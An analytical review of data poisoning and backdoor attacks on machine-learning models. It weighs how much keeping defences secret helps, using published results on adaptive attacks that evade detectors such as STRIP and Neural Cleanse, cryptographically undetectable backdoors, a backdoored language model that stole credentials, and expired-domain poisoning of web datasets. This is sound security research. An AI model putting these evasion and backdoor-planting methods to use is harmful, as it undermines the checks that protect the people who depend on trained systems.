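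Researchers have since broken newer rules that clip or filter updates, again by tailoring the attack to each rule. Both papers assume that the attacker controls 20% of devices, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues later put the realistic limit for this kind of poisoning at 0.01%. The comparisons are good evidence of the relative value of knowing the defence, but the damage in practice would usually be much smaller.

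### When the attacker knows only part of the system

An attacker may also be unsure about the model, the data or the features. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which properties of an input the attacker can see.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method.
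- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

The first three concern knowledge and the last concerns capability. Suciu and colleagues point out that studies of surrogate models had usually hidden only the algorithm, while security companies more often hide features. A malware detector might combine a well-known algorithm and some public features, such as the system functions a program calls, with private features such as a reputation score.

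One experiment measured how much hiding features helps a defender, using a test-time attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. An attacker who knew everything succeeded 80% of the time. Others prepared their attacks on cropped images that lacked a border containing 32% or 62% of the pixels. These attackers appeared to succeed 67% and 86% of the time on their own surrogate models, but only 3% and 7% of the time on the real classifier. Hiding features therefore stopped most of the attacks and left the attackers wrongly confident. That false confidence could matter more to a poisoner, who may have only one attempt and must rely on a rehearsal. However, the experiment tested evasion, so its numbers do not carry over to poisoning.

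Suciu and colleagues had less encouraging evidence for defences that hide training data. They classify Reject on Negative Impact as one of these defences. It trains the model with and without each suspicious example and discards the examples that noticeably lower its accuracy. Their poisoning attack, StingRay, gets round it without seeing the secret training set. StingRay takes correctly labelled examples that resemble the target and gives each a few of the target's features, so that no single example does much harm but together they change how the model classifies the target. The attacker needs to know only that defences look for individually harmful examples.

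In one attack, the attacker wanted a detector to accept a malicious Android app. The poison consisted of harmless apps with ten of the malicious app's features added. It works only if these apps are labelled harmless, and the detector's makers took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial antivirus programs. The attacker did not know how those programs reached their verdicts, and nobody had designed them to catch this kind of poison. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose original versions VirusTotal still considered harmless, 89% kept that label.

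Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain why an attack prepared on a surrogate model sometimes works on the real one. Suppose the attacker can move a poisoned point by a small distance ε. Let g be the gradient of the damage to the real system with respect to that point, and let θ be the angle between g and the gradient that the attacker calculates on the surrogate. To a first approximation, an informed attacker adds ε‖g‖ to the damage, and an attacker with a surrogate adds ε‖g‖cos θ. The value of secrecy is the difference,

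ε‖g‖(1 − cos θ).

A rough surrogate may be good enough. If its gradient is off by 30 degrees, the attacker still does 87% of the damage they would do with the true gradient, and at 60 degrees they do half. Secrecy would stop the attack only if the surrogate's gradient were off by 90 degrees or more. This approximation covers small, smooth changes, but not a filter with a sharp cut-off, where a point just beyond the limit has no effect.

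Demontis and colleagues find that transfer also depends on the stability of the function the attacker is trying to maximise. With a complicated surrogate, this function has many local peaks that may not exist for the real model, so simple surrogates usually produce attacks that transfer better. An attacker who does not know the size or complexity of the company's model can therefore start with a simple surrogate. Experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported this analysis for both poisoning and evasion.

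A defender who reduces the size of g benefits whether or not the attacker is informed. Demontis and colleagues suggest doing this by regularisation. But on the Enron e-mails, Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally increased the damage if the company used the distance filter, apparently because the model could no longer fit the clean data well alongside the poison. The two papers used different attacks and data, so a company would have to test the effect of regularisation on its own system before relying on it.

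Like Biggio and Roli's list, neither framework has a separate dimension for knowledge of the defence.

### Tests since 2025

Recent papers more often distinguish between attackers who know the defence and attackers who do not. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), a typical example, assumes an unaware attacker in its main experiments and tests a fully informed one separately. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that its defence cut the success of one informed attack from 99.99% to 0%, so keeping the defence secret would add no protection against that attack.

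*TRIS* (2026) grades the attacker's knowledge more finely. Its defence is for systems in which a language model looks up documents before answering, and the attacker plants false documents among them. At level 0 the attacker doesn't know about the defence. At level 1 they know its general design, at level 2 they also know the model it uses to compare documents, and at level 3 they know its thresholds and the answer it uses as a check. The main results are for level 0, though the paper also reports experimental support at level 1.

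Its argument for the higher levels is that one document would have to satisfy several unrelated filters at once. That should make an attack harder, but Koh and colleagues' attacks satisfied five filters together and were only a few points weaker for it. How much protection several filters add depends on whether their requirements conflict, which has to be measured with attacks designed to satisfy all of them.

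*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) extends the older results to models that predict a quantity, such as a price, instead of a label. The attacker knows the data, features and model but not the defence. The paper uses the same attack against several defences. The attack accounts for the risk of detection but is not tailored to any one defence. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew the defence might do more harm, but the general attack still achieves its goal. Like Min-Max, the attack shows that an attacker can prepare for defences in general. The paper does not include matching attacks tailored to each defence, so its results do not show how much further damage secrecy prevented.

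A defence can also hide the examples it uses for comparison. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a training set by having someone inspect a small sample, then looking for other points that resemble the poison found there. Even an attacker who has the model that measures resemblance does not know which examples the inspector will pick, because the inspector picks them after the poisoning. The attacker can still aim at the general distribution of clean and poisoned data, much as the attacker in the road-sign example could estimate the radius from similar photographs.

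The approach also creates a conflict that Koh and colleagues' attacker did not face. Bunching the poison helps it past a nearest-neighbour filter, but once an inspector finds one point in the bunch, *SAGE*'s method should find the others. Spreading the poison out avoids this but makes each point less effective. An attacker who did not know which of the two defences a company used could choose the wrong arrangement, so secrecy should help the company more here than it would with five filters that a single attack can get past. *SAGE* acknowledges that an attacker could spread the poison without knowing either the comparison examples or the model, and leaves tests of such attacks to future work.

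## Backdoor detectors tested by attackers who know them

A backdoor detector works only if backdoors leave a trace that clean data and clean models lack. Its designer has to guess what that trace will be, and anyone who reads about the detector learns which trace to avoid. The detector's value against informed attackers depends on whether they can remove the trace without breaking the backdoor.

### The trace each detector relies on

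In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected eight backdoor attacks and 14 defences on an open platform and set out the premise behind each defence. One common premise is that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones by their activations, the layers of intermediate numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses a label. The backdoored sign reader gives the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a yellow square. But it recognises the real ones by their digits and the doctored ones by the square, so their activations differ. Activation Clustering groups the images that share a label by their activations and treats a distinct group as suspicious. Spectral Signatures looks for the same split along the direction in which the activations vary most.

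Neural Cleanse relies on triggers being small. It takes a finished model and, for each label, searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to images of the other classes. Making every sign look like a "give way" sign should mean repainting much of the picture. If the model has a backdoor, however, the search should find something about as small as the trigger. Suppose the smallest changes for seven labels cover 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 12 pixels. The median is 95 and the median distance from it is 10, so the last label has an anomaly index of

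|12 − 95| / 10 = 8.3.

Pang and colleagues treat an index above 2 as a sign, with more than 95% probability, that the label is an outlier.

STRIP assumes that a trigger keeps working when the picture around it changes. It blends each incoming image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the model becomes, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to label k. An ordinary stop sign blended with another sign confuses the model, which might give four labels a probability of 25% each, for an entropy of 1.39. If a yellow square leaves the model 97% sure of "speed limit" whatever the other picture shows, the entropy is only about 0.13, and STRIP rejects the image.

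### How an informed attacker removes the trace

An attacker who trains a model and then publishes it has the most freedom. In adversarial backdoor embedding, described by Pang and colleagues, the attacker trains a second network to detect from the model's activations whether an image carries the trigger, while training the model to prevent that detection. On CIFAR-10 with no defence in place, this attack succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for BadNets, the basic patch attack, so hiding the difference between the activations of triggered and clean images did not reduce the success rate. On a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, it reduced the rate by about seven points.

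Attackers can also use a large trigger to avoid Neural Cleanse, although Pang and colleagues found that a single pixel is often enough for an attack to work. For example, a faint pattern can cover the whole image and alter every pixel slightly. Most of the attacks they tested became much less successful once the trigger was more than 60% transparent, but one that optimised the trigger and the model together still succeeded every time at 80%. Pang and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can evade most individual defences.

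A poisoner who only supplies photographs cannot change how the company trains its model. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, cite Tan and Shokri's 2020 work on bypassing detectors as an example of an attack that alters the training process, then describe three tricks that need only data:

- **Laundry:** the attacker adds some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which stops the model from treating the trigger alone as decisive.
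- **Slow release:** the training images contain only part of the trigger, or a fainter version, and the attacker uses the full trigger later.
- **Target mapping:** the same trigger leads to different labels, depending on the original class of the image or the strength of the trigger.

For the road-sign company, the laundry might be 100 extra photographs of give-way signs with yellow squares, still labelled "give way". The model would have to learn that a square changes the label of a stop sign but not of a give-way sign. This should make the backdoor harder for Neural Cleanse to find, because the square no longer makes the model classify every kind of sign as a speed limit.

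Qi and colleagues combined laundry and slow release in two attacks that challenged the premise of separation. Adap-Blend cuts a faint, image-sized pattern into pieces and puts only some of them in each training image. Adap-Patch uses several small patches in the same way. Mo and colleagues tested five detectors against both attacks, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most about 5%. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught, calculated from the precision and F1 scores that Mo and colleagues report.

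| Detector | Basic patch attack | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 99% | 4% | 1% |
| SCAn (compares activations across classes) | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCo (checks how answers change as the image is degraded) | 18% | 50% | 1% |
| TED (follows an image through the layers) | 91% | 57% | 70% |
| TED-LaST (a revised TED) | 99% | 93% | 91% |

A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would catch 5% of the triggered ones, so STRIP did worse than chance against both adaptive attacks.

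Evasion can make a backdoor less reliable. When Mo and colleagues combined laundry and slow release in an attack of their own, it succeeded 69.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any detection, compared with 99.8% for the basic patch. Even so, the attacker comes out far ahead. STRIP missed about 0.6% of the basic attack's images and 94% of the combined attack's. If it misses working and failed triggers equally often, the share of images that both get past it and fool the model is

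0.998 × 0.006 ≈ 0.6% for the basic attack, and
0.697 × 0.94 ≈ 66% for the combined one.

On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the combined attack still succeeded every time, so there the attacker gave up nothing.

As with the Krum aggregation rule, hiding the use of STRIP protects a company less than the 65-point gap suggests, because an attacker can use the combined attack without knowing which detector the company has. An attacker who had to choose between the two published attacks, and thought any of the first four detectors equally likely, would pick Adap-Patch, because three of the four would catch at most 1% of its images. Secrecy would then help the company only if it used TED, and only a little, because an attacker who knew this would switch to Adap-Blend and get past TED 43% of the time instead of 30%.

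### How many inventors test against an informed attacker

Abad and colleagues' survey found that about 58% of its 183 papers, or roughly 106, consider an adaptive attacker. This does not match the survey's introduction, which is the source of the claim that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against adaptive attacks. The 58% is the figure to use, because the conclusion repeats it and it is consistent with the shares at AI conferences (55%) and security conferences (67%), given how many papers came from each.

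Abad and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The introduction may refer to strong, published adaptive attacks, while the count includes any attack that inventors devised for their own paper. That would fit their finding that most papers rely on old attacks. The two most common, BadNets and Blend, both date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Either way, backdoor research lags behind work on adversarial examples, where Tramèr and colleagues found that by 2020 nearly all inventors were trying adaptive attacks.

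The survey also includes more than 3,000 new experiments. They used five existing attacks, none tailored to the defence under test, so they were a large static test, and many defences failed it. With Spectral Signatures in place, attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, succeeded 41% of the time on average when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95% when 20% was. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors that inspect finished models found backdoors from successful BadNets attacks but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On the full ImageNet, only one defence both stopped the attacks and kept the model usable. Abad and colleagues left every defence at its default settings, which they say probably understates what some can do.

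An attacker could therefore beat Spectral Signatures on these data without having heard of it. In such cases, keeping the defence secret gives very little protection, and an adaptive test would only confirm the failure. Simple tests are still needed alongside adaptive ones. Abad and colleagues warn that a defence that copes with difficult attacks may fail against easy ones. Against one clustering method, for example, the plain BadNets patch succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100.

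Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defence papers evaluate only backdoored models and omit the rate of false alarms on clean ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloadable models have backdoors, and a detector catches 95% of them but flags 5% of clean models. It will flag 9 or 10 backdoored models and about 50 clean ones. A company unwilling to discard that many clean models will raise the threshold for an alarm, which makes it easier for an attacker who knows the detector to stay below it.

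### Whether an inventor's own attack is strong enough

Three recent defences illustrate how much inventors' attacks on their own work can vary in strength.

TED, the detector that Mo and colleagues set out to improve, was their own earlier invention. At each layer of the network, it ranks clean reference images by how similar their activations are to those of the new input, and notes the rank of the nearest one that has the predicted label. Writing this rank as K_l for layer l, TED describes an image by the list

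K₁, K₂, …, K_N.

A genuine speed-limit sign should have another speed-limit sign close by at every layer, so its list might be 1, 1, 1, 1. A stop sign with a yellow square starts out among stop signs and moves towards speed-limit signs only in later layers, so its list might be 60, 45, 12, 1. TED flags unusual lists.

In 2024, the team reported that TED could detect backdoors that used laundry. A year later, they found that it caught only 57% of images from Adap-Blend, which combines laundry with slow release, although both evasion tricks had been in print for years. This result is a good reason not to treat an inventor's first adaptive test as final.

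TED-LaST compares each image only with others that have the same predicted label and gives more weight to the layers where classes separate most clearly. Mo and colleagues tested it on Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and their own combinations of laundry, slow release and target mapping. Its lowest F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 85.6%, at which it caught about 80% of the triggered images. These tests are demanding by the field's standards, and the older detectors did far worse on most of them.

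But none of the attacks was designed to defeat TED-LaST itself. Their training objective rewards correct answers on clean and laundered images and the attacker's chosen answers on poisoned ones. An attack tailored to TED-LaST would also reward low ranks in the layers that the detector weights most heavily. An attacker who only supplies data could use a simpler method. TED-LaST relies on triggered images having to travel some distance from their original class to the target, and Mo and colleagues found that images that travel less are harder to detect. The attacker could therefore make the model confuse two similar signs, such as speed limits of 50 and 80, instead of a stop sign and a speed limit. The results so far show that TED-LaST resists known tricks, many of them aimed at the same weakness in other detectors, but they do not establish W(d), the damage from the best attack on TED-LaST.

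*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, from August 2026, tests its own defence against attacks aimed more directly at it. During training, the defence adds a short side branch to the network, on the theory that a trigger is a simple pattern, which a simple branch will learn first. Extra terms in the training objective push the branch and the main network to learn different things. Removing the branch afterwards should then remove the backdoor.

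An informed attacker should therefore try to keep the backdoor out of the branch, and the paper reports three ways to do this. The attacker knows the clean data and the network's architecture, but cannot interfere once training begins.

| Aim of the attack | Success before the defence | Success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poisoned images slower to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Stop the side branch from learning them | 99.84% | 0.01% |
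| Make their activations resemble those of clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

These attacks target the right premises, but they may have failed for a reason unrelated to the side branch. The paper's explanation is that the attacker optimises the triggers on one surrogate network, and they transfer poorly to a new network that starts from different random parameters. The "before" figures appear to come from the surrogate, because the accuracy on clean images in the first attack was only 88.23%, while an undefended network of the same type reaches about 94% after full training. A fair comparison would train a new, undefended network on the same poisoned images. If the backdoor also failed there, the 0% result would not be evidence that the defence works.

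A stronger attacker would expect new random parameters and optimise the triggers across many surrogates, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices in image defences. The paper used a modest search, with three gradient steps at a time over ten rounds of training, and reported one setting for each attack. A tester could at least check whether more steps or more surrogates changed the results.

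The paper's other experiments suggest where such an attacker might look for weaknesses. The size of the side branch matters a great deal for two complicated triggers, WaNet and Dynamic. WaNet warps the image slightly, and Dynamic varies the trigger from image to image.

| Side branch | WaNet success | Dynamic success |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 81.71% | 86.34% |
| Two blocks (the version proposed) | 1.33% | 1.06% |
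| Three blocks | 80.41% | 65.16% |
| Two blocks, without the attention step | 81.41% | 88.08% |

Neither attack was designed against the side branch, yet each defeats it when the branch is one block too short or too long. The chosen length may just suit these triggers. An attacker who knows the length can adjust the trigger's complexity until the branch no longer captures it, and the paper lists optimised attacks with more complex triggers as a possible threat for future work. Keeping the number of blocks secret might have some value here, but anyone who knows the main network's architecture can work out the number from a published rule.

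*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, to check the labels of training images. If CLIP gives an image's label a low probability, the label may be false. If the defender's own model learns an image unusually fast, the image may contain a trigger. The defence flags images for either reason, then retrains the model to remove what it learned from them.

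To get past both checks, an attacker needs poisoned images that have plausible labels and are no easier to learn than clean data. One of the paper's adaptive attacks starts with correctly labelled images, which already pass the CLIP check, and makes the trigger fainter or masks half of it at random so that the model learns it more slowly. Some of these images escaped detection, but they contained so little of the trigger that the attack succeeded at most 2.4% of the time after the defence. Hiding the trigger therefore conflicted with teaching it to the model. This result is better evidence than the decoy-shortcut tests provide, because the same attack succeeded at least 91% of the time without the defence.

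The second attack was weaker. It mixed features from two classes in one image to confuse CLIP, then gave the image the label of a third class. The mixing made CLIP's choice between the two classes less certain, but CLIP never assigned the third a high probability, so it still flagged the label. Because the attack didn't pass the check it was designed to pass, its low success rate of 0.3% to 1.2% is little evidence of how well a better-designed attack would work.

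Another experiment in the same paper revealed a serious weakness without an adaptive attack. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, CLIP recognises only 13.4% of the digits, little better than random guessing. An existing attack called BPP still succeeded 100% of the time on SVHN after the defence was applied, although two other attacks mostly failed. A company that reads house numbers would be equally exposed to BPP whether or not it disclosed its use of CLIP.

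Running each attack only once can also give misleading results. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. When an inventor's attack on their own defence fails, the result is convincing only if the attack works on an undefended model, targets the quantity the detector measures, and does no better with more effort. None of the three papers shows all of this.

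### What no detector can do

Past detectors may have failed only because nobody has found the right one yet. Pichler and colleagues asked whether any detector could work against every backdoor without any assumption about the attack. They treat detection as a statistical test in which a fair coin decides whether a training set of N examples is clean or contains backdoored data, and the detector must classify it. Clean examples follow a probability distribution P₀, and the attacker's examples follow another, P_b. The detector's error α is the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, so guessing gives α = 0.5.

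The attacker's data must differ substantially from clean data, or there would be nothing to detect. Pichler and colleagues measure the difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and require it to be at least 1 − β. With β = 0 the distributions do not overlap, and with β = 0.5 they may overlap by up to half.

They also make the task easier than it is in practice. The detector sees the training data itself, not just the finished model, and knows P₀ exactly. It does not know P_b. Let |X| be the number of different values that an example can take. Their first theorem states that a detector can guarantee an error of at most α for every such pair of distributions only if

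N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √[ (log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α) ].

Suppose an example can take a million values, the distributions may overlap by half, and the company will accept an error of 10%. Then |X| = 1,000,000, β = 0.5, α = 0.1 and log 2α = −1.609. The requirement is

N ≥ −0.805 + √(0.648 + 499,999 × 1.609) ≈ 896.3,

so the company needs at least 897 examples.

A simple case shows why the number grows with the square root of |X|. Suppose clean data is spread evenly over the million values, and the attacker picks half of the values at random and uses only those. As long as every example is different, someone who does not know which half the attacker picked cannot tell the two datasets apart. Only repeated values reveal the attack, because they are twice as common when there are half as many values to draw from. Even if all the data is the attacker's, 897 examples contain on average about 0.8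 matching pairs, compared with 0.4 in clean data. That difference is too small for a reliable decision, so 897 examples are necessary but not sufficient.

Hiding the detector would not help in this case, because the attacker chooses the half at random and doesn't need to know how the detector works. When |X| is so large that repeats almost never occur, no detector, published or secret, can do better than guessing.

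A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. Even if the distributions overlap by at most a thousandth, Pichler and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples. For a standard set of American traffic signs, the number is 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴. If an example can take infinitely many values, no finite dataset can guarantee an error below 50%. Among the datasets they considered, only small tables needed a manageable number of examples, such as about ten for a classic table of flower measurements.

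Their second theorem is more encouraging, and gives a condition under which a detector certainly exists. If γ is the share of poisoned data, it is enough that

α > 2|X| exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² ).

With a million possible values, this requires about 34 trillion examples even if all the data is poisoned, and 10,000 times as many if only 1% is. Neither theorem shows whether detection is possible with between 897 and 34 trillion examples. With ten possible values and 10% poison, about 106,000 examples are enough. Universal detection is therefore possible for very simple data, such as a form with a few tick-boxes, if the company has enough of it.

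The theorem also does not rule out detectors that rely on assumptions. It concerns detectors that must succeed against every sufficiently different pair of distributions, including ones that no camera would produce. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and real attackers may be unable to use most of the rest. If a detector is given P_b as well as P₀, it only has to compare two known distributions, which may be easy. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in particular circumstances, but they want inventors to state which attacks or data they assume. They say that Shokri and Tan made the same case in 2020.

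An assumption that attackers will be ignorant of the detector is not enough. Pichler and colleagues define a universal detector as one that withstands attacks designed to fool it, which excludes schemes that work only while they are secret. They illustrate the point with a small classifier that has two labels, +1 and −1, and a detector that reduces each example to one number. For a point z with label y, the number is

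f = v · (yz),

where v is a fixed direction. In clean data, f follows a bell curve around some mean μ, and a standard statistical test checks whether the training data does too.

An attacker who knows v reverses the label of a poisoned point and shifts its position so that f becomes 2μ − f. This reflects f about its mean, which leaves a bell curve unchanged, so the attacker can poison any amount of data without changing the distribution of f. In the published example, poisoning half of 150 points moved the classifier's boundary, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of tampering. An attacker who did not know v could not arrange the reflection precisely, so secrecy would have had some value here, and a random v that the company could replace would be a kind of key.

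Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed a different kind of limit on detection in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their attacker trains a model for someone else and adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that makes it behave differently from an honestly trained model. Forgery is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, even for someone who has seen several triggered inputs.

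The attacker's method follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since Goldwasser and colleagues published the design and the backdoor depends only on the key. The usual roles are reversed here, because the defender knows the whole design and still cannot find the weakness. However, a defender who can read the model's code might notice the signature check in this first construction. A second construction, for a simpler type of model built on random features, hides the backdoor even from someone who sees all the parameters and the training data, again under a cryptographic assumption. In that construction, the attacker follows the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers.

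Both constructions need an attacker who controls training, so a poisoner who can only add photographs to the training data cannot use them. They matter to the many companies that build on models trained by others. A better detector, secret or published, would not be enough to protect these companies from such an attacker.

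## Whether the defender can act after the poison is in place

Someone who poisons training data has to commit to the poison before training starts. The company that collects the data can then take its time choosing a filter. It may choose one invented after the attacker planted the poison, whose design could not have leaked before then. Defenders don't have this opportunity in a test-time attack, because the attacker moves last.

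### The order of moves

| Attack | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time attack | The company releases a model and its defence | The attacker tries altered inputs | The attacker keeps trying until one works |
| Poisoned dataset | The attacker plants the data | The company filters the data, trains a model and scans it | The attacker shows the model the trigger |
| Downloaded model | The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor | The company scans the model and perhaps retrains it | The attacker shows the model the trigger |

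A poisoner who plants a backdoor can act again when they use the trigger. They can adjust the trigger then, for example by making it more visible than it was in the training images, but it still has to activate the backdoor they planted.

Attackers who publish a model can sometimes change the attack after a defender has installed it. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a test by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which hid a web address in a small language model. Whoever controlled the address could change the model's hidden behaviour months after installation. A version running inside a coding tool stole the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. A company could probably prevent such later changes by stopping the tool from contacting unknown addresses.

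The order can matter as much as secrecy does. Let L(d, a) again be the damage that attack a does to defence d. If the company commits first, the attacker picks the worst attack for that defence, so the company can do no better than

min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ].

If the attacker commits first and the company then picks the defence that best suits the poison, the damage is

max over a of [ min over d of L(d, a) ],

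which is never larger. In the invented road-sign figures used earlier, an attacker who knew which of two filters the company used succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker who has to commit first does best with a faint pattern on correctly labelled photographs, which succeeds 50% of the time against either filter. Moving second therefore saves the company 30 points, even if the attacker has read the code of both filters. A third filter, invented later, might cut the 50% to 10%.

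These formulas overstate how well the company can defend itself, because they assume it can tell which defence suits the poison. A real company doesn't know whether its data contains any poison. It can run several filters, but each one discards some good photographs.

Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that a game between a poisoner and a filter has no stable pair of fixed strategies. If the company's filter has a radius of 10, the attacker puts the poison just inside it. The company would then prefer a slightly smaller radius, the attacker would move the poison inward, and so on, so the result depends on which side has to fix its strategy first. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats both orders as realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning. A company that installed a published filter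 years ago and never reconsidered it has in effect fixed its strategy first.

Even a small change to training after the poison is in place can stop carefully optimised poison from working. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) proposes a training method that stopped poison prepared on an ordinary surrogate model, but adds that most changes to training would do the same, including a different learning rate. The best attack on the method retrained the surrogate with exactly the same defence and settings. An attacker cannot do that if the company picks its settings after collecting the data. However, Koh and colleagues' attacks on simpler classifiers mostly still worked when the training method changed.

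### People who poison their own pictures

The best evidence on acting after the poison is in place comes from tools that let people poison their own photographs or art. The usual sympathies are reversed here, because the attacker is someone protecting their privacy or livelihood and the defender is a company that trains on their pictures without permission.

*Fawkes* (2020) describes one such tool. It slightly alters a user's photographs before the user posts them, so that a facial recognition model trained on them learns the wrong features. The model should then fail to recognise the user in an unaltered picture, such as a frame from a security camera.

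In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they altered all of one celebrity's training pictures and tested whether the model could identify that person in unaltered ones. Across 20 people, the tools worked well against an older model, which on average misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time and unprotected users 8% of the time.

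The researchers then tried newer models, trained without knowledge of the tools. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, fooled the model it was designed against every time, but failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey still fooled MagFace, but a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces misidentified LowKey's users only 16% of the time, about twice its ordinary error rate.

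Users could not recover by updating the tool. When half of a person's pictures carried the original Fawkes alterations and half carried those of version 1.0, the error rate was 6% on the same model that version 1.0 alone had fooled every time, because the older pictures were enough to identify the person. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in which the user posts new pictures each round and the company keeps all the old ones. Once the company finds a training method that resists the attacks used up to some round, it can train on the pictures from those rounds and ignore later ones, however they were altered.

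A related experiment shows how quickly such alterations can lose their effect. The researchers altered ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers that were among the best in 2015, then tested later classifiers on them. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. The alterations cut accuracy from 93% to 36% on a model from December 2015, but only from 97% to 86% on one from October 2020. The improvement between those dates was uneven, and these were test-time attacks. However, Fawkes and LowKey rely on the same kind of transfer from one model to another.

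Waiting for a better model requires no knowledge of the tool. A company that has the tool can act immediately by running it on a public collection of faces and training on both the original and altered copies. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, and the error rate for protected users fell to that of everyone else. They also trained detectors that found 99.8% of altered pictures. However, a detector trained only on LowKey caught 44% of the pictures altered by Fawkes, so this approach works best when the company has the same tool that altered the pictures.

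Tools for artists have fared similarly. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to damage models that train on the art. Together they have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two other tools on the work of ten artists. People chose between imitations learned from protected art and imitations learned from unprotected art. If the protection did nothing, they would prefer the former 50% of the time. With the best single method of removing the protection, the median rate was above 40% for every tool. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms, and could also remove the poison.

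*Glaze* (2023) had conceded that such tools face an "inherent challenge of being *future-proof*". Replying to criticism, Glaze's developers argued that a tool can help artists a great deal even if somebody eventually breaks it, and that artists will update it and treat their images again. This is a fair defence for new work. But an update cannot change copies that others have already downloaded, as Hönig and colleagues point out about Glaze 2.1, which targeted their methods.

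By 2026, removing the protection no longer took a specialist. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, weakened six kinds of protection by giving ordinary image generators instructions such as "Denoise the image". They also built one of these generators into a protection tool, so that the protection could be designed to withstand it. The protection then survived that generator on only 17% of the images, compared with none before. Knowing the later defence in advance helped little here, perhaps because the generator removes almost any faint pattern.

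### How far the comparison carries over

These results are less reassuring for the road-sign company than they look, because a criminal has to fool only one model, perhaps for only a week, while someone hiding from facial recognition has to fool every model that anyone trains in the years ahead. If the company finds the backdoor with a better scanner two years later, the harm may already have happened.

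Fawkes and Glaze also rely on faint alterations tuned to particular models, and a new model may not be affected by them. A yellow square on a mislabelled stop sign is an ordinary visible pattern, which a better model can learn just as well as an old one. To remove it, the company needs a better filter or scanner, not just a newer model. Filters and scanners have a much weaker record. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, existing attacks got past many defences without being tailored to them, so acting last doesn't help a company if its best available defence doesn't work.

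Companies can also use public tools to generate unlimited poisoned examples to learn from, whereas a criminal can keep the method private. The sign company would consider its filter successful if it detected and discarded poisoned images, but that outcome can also suit an artist. *Nightshade* (2023) notes that if a company discards the poisoned images it detects, the tool has worked as a "do-not-train" filter.

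### Data that changes after a check

Whether the company acts last depends on when it checks the data. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so users have to download the images themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can change images after they are listed but before they are downloaded. Some of the listed domains expire, and a new owner can put any picture at the old address. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains in ten such datasets and, without poisoning anything, recorded over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

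A local simulation replaced 1,000 of the dataset's images, or 0.00025% of them. In 60% of cases, a model trained on the altered dataset misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted.

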